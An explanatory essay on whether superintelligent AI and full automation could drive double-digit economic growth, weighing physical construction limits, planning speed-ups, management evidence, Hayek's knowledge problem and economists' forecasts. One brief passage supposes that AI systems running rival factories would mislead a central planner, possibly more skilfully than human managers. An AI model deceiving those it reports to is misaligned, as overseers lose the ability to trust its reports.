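Growth of 12 to 15% in a single year is fairly common, often after a bad year. Over a decade or more, the fastest-growing large economies have averaged around 10% a year. A higher investment share doesn't guarantee faster growth. West Germany doubled its output sooner than the Soviet Union while investing about the same share of it, and China's investment share reached a record in 1959, just before a collapse.

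Very small economies can grow faster than 10% a year. Guyana's GDP grew by about 40% a year between 2020 and 2024, after foreign oil companies brought in floating production platforms. The companies supplied the equipment and expertise, and the platforms needed few local workers. A large country couldn't repeat this, because no one outside it could supply enough equipment.

### Why has growth stopped at about 10%?

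Young's figures for South Korea show how labour limits growth. Economists estimate the effect of each input by multiplying its growth by its share of income, which in Korea was about 0.3 for capital and 0.7 for labour:

0.3 × 13.7% + 0.7 × 6.4% + 1.7% = 10.3%

Korea's capital grew by 13.7% a year, its labour by 6.4% after adjusting for education, and its productivity by 1.7%. Labour grew that fast because the share of Koreans in work rose from 27% to 36% and far more of them finished school. Neither change could continue indefinitely, so labour can't grow at that rate for long.

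Full automation would remove this limit. When production still needs workers, doubling capital alone raises output by only 23%. If capital did all the work, its weight in the growth calculation would rise from 0.3 to 1, and the same growth in capital and productivity would raise output by 15.4% a year. The extra output could fund still more capital, so growth would speed up.

Those diminishing returns are the second reason for the ceiling. China invested about two-fifths of its GDP in both 2007 and 2024, but its economy grew by 14% in 2007 and 5% in 2024. Returns diminished earlier in the Soviet Union. Allen reports that the share of unfilled jobs on the first shift rose from 1% in 1960 to 12% in 1985, and a Soviet planning official said that a tenth or more of new capital stood idle for lack of workers. Annual growth in Soviet GDP per head fell from 3.4% in the 1950s to 0.7% in the 1980s.

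Robots could have staffed the empty shifts, but they would not have improved the government's choice of projects. Allen thinks Soviet planners wasted huge sums modernising old factories that they should have closed, and moving oil and mining to Siberia as older fields ran down. Full automation removes the diminishing returns that come from a shortage of workers, but not those that come from poorer ores or bad investments.

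If labour no longer limited growth, China's investment share would be enough for much faster growth. China reinvested 47% of its output in 2011. With Binder's maximum rate of about 0.6 a year, that share would give growth of roughly 0.28 a year, so output would double every two and a half years once the economy had the right mix of industries. China has come close, in peacetime, to the saving that Binder's central case requires, though much of its investment went into housing.

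The third reason is imported know-how. Japan, South Korea and China could grow at 10% partly because they copied methods that richer countries had spent decades developing. An automated American economy would have no richer country to copy. Even copying takes time, since firms have to train engineers and managers, and the gains shrink as a country catches up.

In Binder's calculation, growth comes from building more factories of the kinds that already exist. AI could also speed up this copying, since every new plant could run the same software as the best existing one and no one would need training. But the country would have to keep buying the most advanced lithography machines abroad until AI learned to make them, so its supply would depend on how fast their makers could expand.

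## How much faster could a superintelligence go than human managers and planners?

Human managers ran both the wartime conversions and the peacetime investment drives, so neither record shows directly how fast a superintelligence could do the same work. The one-year transformation in *AI 2027* depends on a guess that a superintelligence would be about five times faster.

### The case for a fivefold speed-up

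Daniel Kokotajlo explained this guess to Luisa Rodriguez, in *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, an interview that 80,000 Hours recorded in September 2025. His argument runs as follows:

1. With enough political will, ordinary people can convert an economy within a few years, as they did in the Second World War.
2. People differ greatly in how fast they can do this. The best are far better than those at the 90th percentile, who are noticeably better than the average.
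3. If some inherent limit lay just above human ability, the best people would all perform about equally well. They don't, so the limit is probably much higher.
4. Elon Musk may be twice as fast as other leading industrialists, and a superintelligence should be at least twice as fast as Musk.
5. Two doublings make a factor of four, and Kokotajlo's overall guess is "maybe five times faster".

Competitors who are all close to a limit tend to perform about equally well. Olympic finalists, for example, usually finish the 100 metres within a few tenths of a second of one another, probably because they are all close to what a human body can do. Kokotajlo points out that SpaceX has moved several times faster than its rivals, so rocket companies in general can't have been close to a limit.

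SpaceX's speed relative to its rivals is reasonable evidence that most managers waste a lot of time, but weaker evidence about how much time the best managers waste. Even with quick permits, Musk's two Tesla plants in Shanghai took about nine months each, and much of that time went on physical work. SpaceX is also a single company that people remember because it succeeded. It differs from its rivals in its designs and its tolerance for failed tests as well as its management.

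Kokotajlo expects lobbyists, regulation and people's slowness to adopt new technology to slow the transformation "enormously", and says this is why the transformation takes a whole year in his scenario. He argues that wartime managers faced the same obstacles and overcame them with time and effort, so the wartime record already includes the delay. If a superintelligence overcomes obstacles faster than people do, it should overcome these faster by the same multiple. The argument would fail only if there were a specific shortage that no one could get around. Critics have suggested several minerals, but he found that none came close to changing the result.

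Adding a separate delay for shortages would count them twice. But the wartime government could ban civilian production and settle lawsuits that held up construction. A peacetime planner without such powers would start from a slower base rate. In an example from Cotra and Lee's debate, Waymo already has working driverless taxis but will need years to build enough of them and get approval to replace most taxi drivers.

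Applying the multiplier to the whole wartime record is a bigger problem, because it assumes that a superintelligence could shorten every delay by the same factor, including the time concrete takes to harden.

### Time that planning cannot shorten

Suppose a share s of a project's schedule is physical time that no amount of planning can shorten, and better planning makes the rest k times faster. The total speed-up is then:

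1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ k)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after the engineer Gene Amdahl, who used the same reasoning in 1967 to show how little some programs gain from extra processors. The table gives the total speed-up for several values.

| Physical share of the schedule | Rest 5 times faster | Rest 10 times faster | Rest 100 times faster | Rest takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0 | 10.0 | 100 | no limit |
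| 5% | 4.2 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 10% | 3.6 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 20% | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 30% | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

No planner, however intelligent, can make a project five times faster if more than a fifth of the schedule is physical work that planning can't shorten. If planning makes the rest of the schedule ten times faster, the physical share has to be 11% or less to reach a fivefold speed-up.

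Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* argues that forecasters have thought carefully about how good AI systems might be but not about how hard particular technologies are to develop. Kokotajlo's argument has a similar gap. Differences between industrialists are evidence about k, but the result depends at least as much on s.

Physical work limits how much faster planning and engineering could speed up a chip plant's schedule. In *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, an engineer who works on chip yields thinks AGI could speed up the planning of a plant tenfold and the work of its engineers 100 to 1,000-fold. If half the schedule were physical work that AGI could not speed up, doing the other half 1,000 times faster instead of 100 times faster would increase the total speed-up only from 1.98 to 2.00.

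The robot factory with its own gas power station gives a rough estimate of s, the share of a project's time spent on physical work. On its slowest schedule, the factory took 60 months to reach full output, and 12 of those months were physical work. That makes s 20%, so perfect planning could make the project five times faster. But a government at war already waives permits and sends scarce equipment to urgent projects first, which cuts the schedule to 24 months. Physical work still takes 12 of those months, so a superintelligence could at most double that speed.

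Willow Run, Ford's wartime bomber plant, had more room for improvement because physical work took up a smaller share of the project's three years. If that work took nine months, as was usual for wartime aircraft plants, it made up 25% of the total, and instant planning would have made the project four times as fast. Planning ten times faster would have made it about three times as fast.

These cases suggest that a superintelligence might go two to four times faster than wartime managers. American mobilisation took three and a half years from Roosevelt's call for aircraft to its peak, so at that speed it would take 10 to 21 months. The one-year timeline in *AI 2027* requires a speed-up of 3.5 times, which is near the top of this range. However, mobilisation mostly meant making weapons in existing or quickly built plants, which is easier than doubling the supply of electricity.

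The physical work can take less time. Robots that work through the night would shorten construction. If they cut the factory's 12 months of physical work to eight, the maximum speed-up over the 24-month schedule would rise from twofold to threefold. A planner can also choose projects that are quicker to build, such as solar farms instead of nuclear reactors.

These multipliers don't apply to Binder's estimate of four to five years for doubling electricity. His hypothetical planner already has perfect foresight, so a superintelligence couldn't beat his dates just by planning better, though it could by shortening construction or finding better production methods. With existing methods and plants running day and night, removing all construction lags would cut the first doubling from 4.1 years to 2.4, a speed-up of only 1.7 times.

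### What is better allocation worth?

A planner can also raise output by moving workers and capital to where they produce more. Suppose one firm would earn 5% a year on another million dollars of machinery and its competitor would earn 20%. Moving a million dollars of machinery from the first firm to the second would raise output by $150,000 a year without anyone inventing or building anything.

Hsieh and Klenow (2008), in *Misallocation and Manufacturing TFP in China and India*, estimated how much countries lose by misallocating capital and labour. They compared plants' revenue productivity, the value a plant produces from a given amount of capital and labour. In their model, an efficient market would eliminate differences in revenue productivity, because productive plants would expand until their prices fell. A plant with unusually high revenue productivity is therefore too small, perhaps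 because it can't borrow, while one with unusually low revenue productivity may be relying on subsidies.

If China and India had allocated resources among plants as well as the United States did, manufacturing productivity would have been 30–50% higher in China and 40–60% higher in India. Removing every difference between plants in the same industry would have raised productivity by 86–115% in China, 100–128% in India and 30–43% in the United States. Hsieh and Klenow warn that these larger figures are not adjusted for errors in the data or the model.

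Later work suggests that the American figure is much too high. If a plant misreports its sales or the value of its machines, its resources look misallocated even when they aren't. Bils, Klenow and Ruane (2021), in *Misallocation or Mismeasurement?*, detected such errors by comparing how a plant's revenue and inputs grow. Their correction reduced the potential gains by 20% in India and 60% in the United States. Applying it to Hsieh and Klenow's American figures would leave a gain of only 12–17%.

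Measured efficiency depends on how statisticians prepare the data. Rotemberg and White (2021), in *Plant-to-Table(s and Figures)*, compared the usual, cleaned version of the American manufacturing census with what plants had originally reported. Measured efficiency was about five times higher in the cleaned data in 2002 and 2007, and 50 times higher in 2012. The original reports may be full of mistakes, or the cleaning may remove real differences between plants.

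Carrillo, Donaldson and colleagues (2026), in *Misallocation in Firm Production*, avoided much of this problem by studying construction contracts that Ecuador's government awards by lottery, so that chance decides which firms get more work. They followed about 9,000 firms through more than 18,000 lotteries and measured how much the winners' sales and costs rose. If resources were badly allocated, an extra dollar of inputs would produce much more in some firms than in others. They found little difference, and estimated that misallocation cost the sector only 1.6%. When they instead made the standard assumption that doubling a firm's inputs doubles its output, the same data gave an estimate of 66%.

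Evidence from one industry in one country isn't conclusive, and the method covers only firms that took part in the lotteries. But construction is the industry that a fast-growing economy would have to expand most in absolute terms, and it has a reputation for waste. If reallocation gains so little even among builders, a planner's advantage would have to come from elsewhere.

A 15% gain in American productivity would equal about six years of growth at recent rates. In an automated economy that already doubled every 14 months, the same gain would shorten the doubling time by about two months.

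All of these studies measure misallocation among existing firms in the same industry. They don't measure how much a shortage of machine-tool plants would slow an industrial explosion, and that shortage is the main obstacle in Binder's conversion. Companies haven't built the extra plants because, without robots, nobody needs them yet.

### How much do good managers add?

Syverson found that an American plant at the 90th percentile of productivity in its industry makes 1.92 times as much as one at the 10th percentile from the same measured inputs. Management explains part of this gap.

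*What Drives Differences in Management Practices?* (Bloom, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2019) uses a survey of about 35,000 American factories, run with the Census Bureau in 2010 and again in 2015. Its 16 questions covered how managers monitored production, set targets and rewarded staff, and each plant received a score from 0 to 1. In 2010, 18% of plants scored at least 0.75 and 27% scored below 0.5. About 40% of the variation in scores was between plants in the same firm, so even companies that know how to run a plant well often fail to do it everywhere.

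The gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles of management accounted for about 22% of the gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles of productivity. Combined with Syverson's figure, that implies a productivity difference of around 15%. A typical plant, which starts in the middle, would gain about 7% from management at the 90th percentile. If it could close the whole productivity gap with the 90th percentile, including differences in technology and staff, it would gain nearly 40%. Davidson and Hadshar estimate a far larger gain, with output per worker tripling if all firms were as well run as the top ones. Part of the difference is that output per worker also depends on how much machinery each worker has, which better management doesn't supply.

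The survey shows that well-managed plants are more productive, but something else could cause both the good management and the productivity. A randomized experiment in India gives better evidence of cause. For *Does Management Matter?* (2013), Bloom, Eifert and colleagues gave free consulting to randomly chosen plants of large textile firms. The plants that adopted the advice raised their productivity by 17% in the first year through better quality, greater efficiency and smaller inventories. Annual profits rose by an estimated $325,000, according to J-PAL's *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India*, though the sample included only 17 firms.

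The owners missed these profits mainly because they didn't know about the practices or doubted they would work. Competition hadn't driven out the badly run firms because good owners had too little time to manage more plants. An AI manager could bring the best known practices to every plant and would still have time to manage them all as the firm grew.

American manufacturers probably have less to gain from better management than Indian ones do. *Management as a Technology?* (Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen, 2015) compared over 10,000 firms in 30 countries and found that the United States had the highest average management score, weighted by firm size.

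These studies compare humans with other humans, so they can't show what a manager better than any human would achieve. They also measure how well plants run, while Kokotajlo's fivefold guess is about how quickly people can build and convert them. Still, they give little support to the idea that ordinary management wastes four-fifths of an economy's potential.

### The socialist calculation debate

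A superintelligence could improve individual firms and leave markets to coordinate them, or it could replace the markets. Economists have argued for a century about whether any planner could do that.

Ludwig von Mises, an Austrian economist, began the debate in 1920. A planner who wants to build a railway has to decide how much steel to use and how much labour to use to save steel. In a market, prices show how valuable each is in its other uses. Mises argued that if the state owns all the factories, nobody buys or sells capital goods, so they have no real prices and the planner can't tell which method is cheaper.

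In the 1930s, Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied that a planning board could set prices itself. State-owned firms would take these prices as given and choose the cheapest methods. The board would raise the price of steel if there was a shortage and lower it if steel piled up.

The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich found another way to get such prices. In 1939 a plywood trust asked him how to share different kinds of wood among its machines. He worked out a general method, now called linear programming, for making the most of limited resources, and later shared a Nobel prize for this work.

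Suppose a factory has 100 tonnes of steel and 80 hours of machine time. A crane takes two tonnes and one hour, and the planner values it at 3. A pump takes one tonne and one hour, and the planner values it at 2. The best plan is to make 20 cranes and 60 pumps, worth 180 in total. With one more tonne of steel, the factory could make 21 cranes and 59 pumps, worth 181, so an extra tonne is worth 1. An extra hour of machine time is also worth 1.

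Economists call these values shadow prices. If an extra tonne of steel is worth 1 at one factory and 2 at another, the planner should send it to the second. Kantorovich therefore showed that a planner can calculate useful prices without a market, which answers Mises as long as the planner knows all the other numbers.

In "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945), Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could know everything an economy needs, because much of that knowledge is "of the kind which by its nature cannot enter into statistics". A shipper knows which lorries will return half-empty this week, and a shopkeeper knows which stock could cover a late delivery. Some of this knowledge goes out of date before anyone can report it. Some is tacit, meaning people can use it but can't put it into words, like a machinist's feel for when a tool is about to break. Other knowledge doesn't exist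 until someone tries a new product or method and finds out whether it works.

People may also lie. If the factory's manager hides 20 hours of machine time to get an easier target, the planner calculates that the best plan is 40 cranes and 20 pumps, worth 160. The arithmetic is correct, but the factory produces a ninth less value than it could. Soviet planners often raised a factory's target after it exceeded the old one, so managers had good reason to hide capacity. False harvest reports did far more damage during the Great Leap Forward.

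### Was arithmetic ever the limit?

Calculation was certainly one limit on the early Soviet planners, because they had to work out their plans by hand. It matters much less now. Checking whether a plan for ten million products is consistent takes about a billion multiplications if each product uses 100 inputs, and a modern AI chip can do that in well under a second. Finding the best plan takes many more steps, but firms already use linear programming on problems with millions of variables.

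On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated algorithm that solves a problem Sophie Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026), calls one of the two big open problems in optimisation. It is strongly polynomial, which means it solves linear programmes efficiently, in a number of arithmetic steps that doesn't depend on how many digits the numbers have. This is a major result in mathematics, but it changes little for economic planning, because if a manager hides 20 hours of machine time, a faster algorithm still produces the same inferior plan, only sooner.

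Many investment decisions aren't linear. A country can't build half a chip plant for half the price and get half the chips, so planners have to choose whole plants and allow for economies of scale. These problems can be far harder to solve exactly than linear ones. A superintelligence would probably find good approximate answers, which is all that firms manage today.

### Does AI change Hayek's answer?

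Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens Hayek's case against central planning in two ways. It can turn local knowledge into data that someone elsewhere can use, and it can process much more data than the people at any headquarters can.

Their model includes a headquarters and two local managers, who might run cafés in the same chain. No contract can specify how much effort a manager should put into learning what the neighbours like to eat. A manager who owns the café has more reason to make this effort, while a headquarters that owns both cafés can coordinate them better. Central ownership is definitely more efficient if:

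λ > 1 + 3α

λ is how many times more valuable a manager's effort becomes when headquarters directs both cafés together, and α is the share of the value of that effort that a manager could get by working alone. If α is 0.2, coordination has to make effort at least 1.6 times as valuable. This condition applies only if headquarters can use the managers' local knowledge. If it can't, headquarters gains nothing by owning the cafés, and the managers should own them, as Hayek would have expected.

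The second part of the model limits how many cafés headquarters can keep track of. With N cafés and enough attention for K of them, the condition becomes:

λ > (N ÷ K) × (1 + α(N + 1) ÷ (N − 1))

For a chain of 100 cafés with the same α, λ must be above 12 if headquarters can follow only ten of them, but only above 1.2 if AI lets it follow all 100.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also describe firms that have already become more centralised. The head office of Mrs. Fields Cookies used software in the 1980s to tell shops when to mix dough and hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores by satellite from 1987, and its head office chose what each store stocked. The four largest American retailers' share of sales rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%.

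These examples show that computers help large firms run many similar shops, but not that a planner could replace markets. Walmart still competes with other retailers, uses market prices to decide what to buy, and can lose customers if it gets their tastes wrong.

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a reply to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, Goldfarb argues that AI could just as easily decentralize decisions. A café chain's head office has its own unspoken knowledge, such as how to forecast demand and negotiate with suppliers. If AI makes that knowledge available to everyone, a café owner may no longer need the chain. Goldfarb cites an experiment in which individuals with AI did as well as teams without it. He also expects AI to spread quickly, as personal computers and the internet did, so headquarters would not be alone in having it.

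The Indian textile experiment supports Goldfarb on one point. An early version of *Does Management Matter?* reported that better information led owners to delegate more decisions to their middle managers. Owners could delegate more because they could now see what the managers were doing. But they were delegating to people, and an owner with a capable AI might prefer to let the AI decide.

In *Would AI-Enabled Communism Work?*, Acemoglu (2023) accepts that AI could make central planning work in theory, but points out that planned economies have usually done worse than markets at innovating and responding to rapid change. He also warns that even benign centralisation would have economic and political drawbacks. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig themselves think local decisions may work better in periods of turbulence and innovation. An economy that doubled every year or two would always be in such a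 period.

### What a planner of automated factories would know

Full automation would weaken some of Hayek's objections more than Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's café example suggests. A robot's skill is software, so a planner can copy it even if nobody can put it into words. The robot also records what it does, and a planner can check a factory's reported steel use against the steel mill's deliveries. It would be much harder for a factory to hide machine time.

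Before then, people in existing companies would still hold much of the necessary knowledge. The engineers who make lithography machines or turbine blades might not want to teach an AI that will replace them, and their employers might not want to give away trade secrets. A planner could pay them, but it would have to judge whether they had shared everything they knew.

If rival owners ran the automated factories, their AI systems would also have reasons to mislead the planner and might do it more skilfully than any human manager. A state that owned all the factories could avoid this, but if copies of one AI ran them, they might all make the same mistake. Competing firms are more likely to try different approaches, and other firms can copy the ones that work. To get the same benefit, a planner would have to fund rival designs deliberately and be willing to admit that its favourite had failed.

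No planner can collect knowledge that nobody has yet. Binder's light solar grid, for example, depends on a catalyst that no one has tested for long enough. A superintelligence could design better tests and run many at once, but it might still have to wait months for a reliable answer.

Hayek's objections matter least in the first years of a conversion, when most of the new output would be steel, machines and power stations. A planner can test whether these work and estimate how many it needs. Consumer goods are harder to plan, because people with ten times today's income might want things they have never been able to buy.

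## Why do most economists expect slower growth?

Most economists who have published forecasts expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to annual growth, even when they expect AI to improve very quickly. In 2023 the consultancy McKinsey expected an extra 0.1 to 0.6 points a year, according to Cunningham's table of forecasts. The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas are more optimistic in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (September 2026). They consider growth of 4–5% a year a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, but growth above 10% extremely unlikely.

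Moll and Imas advise people to consider how rich a country will be before considering its growth rate. Growth of 4.7% a year doubles a country's income in 15 years, which already sounds like a lot. Growth of 16.6% multiplies it by ten in 15 years and by a hundred in 30. Starting with income levels is a good way to catch careless forecasts, but it can't show that a hundredfold rise is impossible, and Moll and Imas accept that nothing in standard growth theory rules one out.

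Economists are also cautious because earlier technologies did not change America's long-run growth rate. The Stanford economist Charles Jones points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, even as electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet arrived. Perhaps the economy needed all of them just to keep growing at 2%, and AI will sustain that rate for a few more decades. Jones calls this view pessimistic but possible.

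### Weak links

Jones's main explanation is weak links, which are tasks that are hard to speed up or replace and so limit the output of everything that depends on them. The economist Michael Kremer built a well-known model of weak links in 1993 and named it after the O-rings, the rubber seals that leaked in cold weather and destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

Suppose 100 designers and 100 builders produce 100 houses a year, and every house needs one set of plans and one building job. AI then makes designers a thousand times as productive. If the designers can't build, the economy still produces 100 houses, because the builders were already busy. If nearly all the designers become builders, it produces almost 200, so a thousandfold improvement in half the work at most doubles output.

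That example is extreme because better plans never save any building work. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one task can replace another. At zero, the tasks have to be done in fixed proportions. Below one, they are complements, so the share of spending that goes to a task falls when it gets cheaper. The table shows the factor by which output rises when one of two equally important tasks becomes a thousand times cheaper.

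| Elasticity of substitution | Workers stay in their old task | Workers can switch tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| 1 | 32 | 32 |

Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports a similar calculation by Jones, in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by only 19%. An elasticity of substitution of 0.2 gives the same figure if the displaced workers contribute nothing elsewhere. If they could all do the other half of the work, the gain would be nearly 140%. Jones's figure therefore depends as much on what displaced workers do next as on weak links.

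In programming, AI has so far increased coding much more than finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that it raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, and downloads did not rise to match. If coding were half the work of a release and nobody switched tasks, 180% more coding would mean 18% more releases at an elasticity of substitution of 0.2 and 47% more at 0.5. The observed 30% lies between these estimates. But these are early results, and AI may take over more of the testing and planning too.

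Jones and Tonetti built a model in which machines gradually take over tasks in both production and research. They find that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's. Automating a task therefore has a lasting benefit, because productivity at that task then grows at the machines' faster rate. Jones concludes that growth could explode, "but slowly". In his main simulation, income per person is only 4% above its old trend in 2040 and 19% above it in 2060, but about two and a half times the trend by 2100.

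### Spending moves to whatever stays scarce

When a product becomes cheap, it usually takes up less of people's spending, which limits how much it can add to GDP. In the house example, with an elasticity of 0.5 and workers who can switch, design falls from 50% of spending to 3%. Making design another thousand times cheaper would raise output by only 6%.

The same thing could happen to factory goods. In the earlier example, people always spent a fifth of their money on goods, so each doubling of goods raised GDP by 15%. With an elasticity of 0.5, that share would fall as goods got cheaper. If the output of services stayed the same while that of goods doubled every year, GDP would grow by 11% in the first year, 6% in the second, 3% in the third and 1.5% in the fourth. Even unlimited goods would raise GDP by only 25% in total.

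Computers are Jones's favourite example. People have about 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s, but they are not 100 million times more productive. Jones shows that computers' share of the value the economy produces has stayed between about 3 and 4.5% since the mid-1980s, because computer prices fell so fast.

This evidence could also support a forecast of faster growth. If the elasticity had been 0.5 and nobody had found new uses for computers, their share would have shrunk to almost nothing. It held up because firms kept finding new tasks for them. AI could find new uses for itself, and for robots, much faster than people found uses for computers.

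The argument about spending also applies better to consumption than to investment. In an industrial explosion, most output would be machines and buildings that firms buy, which GDP counts as investment. Suppose investment made up half of all spending and its volume doubled in a year, while consumption stayed the same. If falling prices kept investment at half of spending, GDP would rise by about 41%. Measured growth could therefore be very high while the economy was building factories, then slow down once people wanted to consume what the factories made.

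Some things would stay scarce whatever AI did. Conversable Economist gives land and natural resources as examples. Binder's input-output calculations include the rising cost of mining, which slows physical growth only a little. But they don't show the price people would pay for a house in a popular city.

### Five conditions for double-digit growth

Moll and Imas argue that AI would produce double-digit growth soon only if five assumptions all held:

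- Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what machines produce.
- Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy much economic value.
- AI automates research and makes technology improve explosively.

If each of the five assumptions had an independent 70% chance of holding, the chance that all of them held would be 17%. The assumptions are not independent, though, because an AI that could automate research would probably also help automate factories and defend computer networks.

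The assumption of fast automation is the hardest to meet, because AI would have to quickly take over work in small firms, hospitals and building sites as well as software companies. Moll and Imas expect "long and variable lags" in automation, borrowing Milton Friedman's phrase about monetary policy.

Spending would move away from automated products if people wanted things that machines couldn't fully produce. Moll and Imas list messy jobs, scarce physical inputs and "relational goods", which people value partly because another person provides them. A parent might pay for a human nursery teacher even if a robot did the job well. Such preferences would slow GDP growth, but they wouldn't stop robots from building power stations.

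Demand could fall if automation takes wages from people who would have spent them, and firms might then see no reason to expand. Governments could replace the lost demand by taxing owners and paying households. If they didn't, most private investors would eventually lack customers for what the new machines made.

Cyberattacks would matter less in a faster-growing economy. If they destroyed 5% of the capital stock each year, they would act like extra depreciation and lower capital growth by about five percentage points. That would halve a growth rate of 10%, but reduce one of 60% only to about 55%.

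Double-digit growth does not seem to require explosive progress in technology. Trammell and Korinek review the economic models of full automation and find that automating production alone would greatly raise growth, because machines could then make more machines. Automating research would speed this up, but might not be enough by itself. Binder's doubling time of about a year assumes no new technology.

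Moll and Imas have also bet that American GDP per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. They could win this bet even if growth reached 12%, which would refute their forecast that it will stay below 10%.

### A model that reaches 15% by 2030

Economists can get double-digit growth from their models by assuming enough automation. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents a model from the Anthropic Institute and gives three scenarios, without probabilities, for the United States at the start of 2030.

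| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces workers | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Capital stock compared with no AI | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
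| Growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

The growth figures are continuous rates, so 15.4% means GDP rises by about 16.6% over the year. If that growth continued, income per person would double in a little under five years.

A simple formula gives the approximate effect of AI on total factor productivity:

productivity gain ≈ labour's share of income × tasks affected × how often people use AI × gain per task

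In the extreme scenario, this is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.144. The gain per task is expressed as a logarithm, so 0.8 means that productivity rises 2.2-fold. The exact gain is 13.4%, less than half of the 32% rise in GDP.

Much of the rest comes from extra capital. A rough calculation suggests that the larger capital stock raises GDP by about 23%, while higher unemployment lowers it by about 5%. AI replaces workers in most of its uses and creates no new tasks for them, so firms need far more computers and other equipment. Investors fund this equipment because the return on capital rises from 6.5% to 8.3%.

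This would require extra capital worth about 2.2 years of 2024 GDP, and investors would have to add nearly all of it between mid-2026 and the start of 2030. Unless foreigners paid for a large part, this would take about half of everything Americans produced in that time, on top of ordinary investment. The model doesn't include saving decisions. Korinek and colleagues assumed a fairly generous supply of capital because computing equipment is quick to build and companies can raise money for it worldwide. If investors responded to higher returns only a third as strongly as the model assumes, GDP would be 21% higher instead of 32%.

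The model is cautious in other ways. It leaves out rapid progress in robotics, so it stops at 2030. Human work that AI can't do limits growth, and the people who do it earn more. In the extreme scenario, wages for electricians, care workers and others outside cognitive jobs are 34% higher than they would have been without AI, while wages in cognitive jobs are 11.5% lower. Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

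Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026 about what AI would be able to do and how widely people would use it. When they put the answers into the model, the median result was growth of 5.3% in 2030, which is faster than most economists predict.

### What economists expect if AI improves rapidly

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey, run from October 2025 to February 2026, of 69 economists, 52 AI experts and 38 forecasters with strong track records. The economists gave a 14% chance to a scenario of rapid progress, in which AI by 2030 can run a business as well as a competent chief executive, and robots can do every task in automated factories. Even in that scenario, the median economist expected growth of only 3.5% a year, compared with about 2.5% in the forecast that did not assume it. The economy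 would be 25% larger by 2050 than in that forecast.

The economists were quite uncertain. Their 80% range for growth in 2050 under rapid progress ran from 1% to 7%. Some pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Others mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, or shortages of chips and power, or noted that no developed country had sustained double-digit growth.

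The economists also expected 55% of American adults to be working or looking for work in 2050 if AI progressed rapidly, down from 62.6% in 2025. Such a high share is hard to reconcile with robots having been able to do all factory work for 20 years by then, unless people kept most other jobs because of law, slow adoption or customers' preferences. These economists may have adjusted their usual forecasts a little instead of working out what such robots could build. The respondents who predicted the fastest growth mentioned scientific breakthroughs more often.

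### Why growth explodes in other models

A task that holds back growth stops doing so once machines can do it. Restrepo, in a 2025 chapter on artificial general intelligence, distinguishes "bottleneck" work, which is necessary for continued growth, from "supplementary" work, which isn't. In his model, machines take over all the bottleneck work as computing power expands, and output then grows with computing power. People may still do some supplementary work, such as performing in theatres, but a shortage of it doesn't limit growth.

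Growth in *GATE* also becomes explosive near full automation, even with the frictions that Epoch AI added. But the results of *GATE* and the Anthropic Institute's model are closer than their reputations suggest. With those frictions, world output in *GATE* grows by 12% a year when machines do 40% of tasks. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, American output grows by about 15% when people use AI for 30% of work. Both models produce double-digit growth once AI does about a third of the work, so much of the disagreement is about when that will happen.

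Research could also accelerate growth. Korinek and colleagues use an estimate that a lasting 1% rise in research spending eventually increases the stock of useful ideas by 0.35%. If 1% more ideas raises output by 1%, and a fixed share of output goes to research, an initial 1% increase in ideas leads to another 0.35%, then 0.12%, and so on, for a total increase of about 1.5%. Each round is smaller than the last, so growth doesn't explode, as it would if each 1% led to more than another 1%.

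*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) examines two ways automation could strengthen this process. Progress in one field can speed up research in others, and higher output can pay for more research. In one simulation, where AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, the model reaches a singularity (infinite growth at a definite date) within six years. Actual growth would hit physical limits long before becoming infinite, so the result is better evidence that growth would speed up than of how far it would go.

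Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent the explosion if automation advances fast enough, but sceptics doubt that it will. Anton Korinek co-wrote both this paper and the Anthropic Institute's study, which finds that research adds very little by 2030. In the study's extreme scenario, AI increases the stock of ideas by only 0.6%, because the effects take decades to build up and the model omits some of the feedback between research and automation. Korinek and colleagues say their estimate of this effect is probably too low.

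### What interest rates say about investors' expectations

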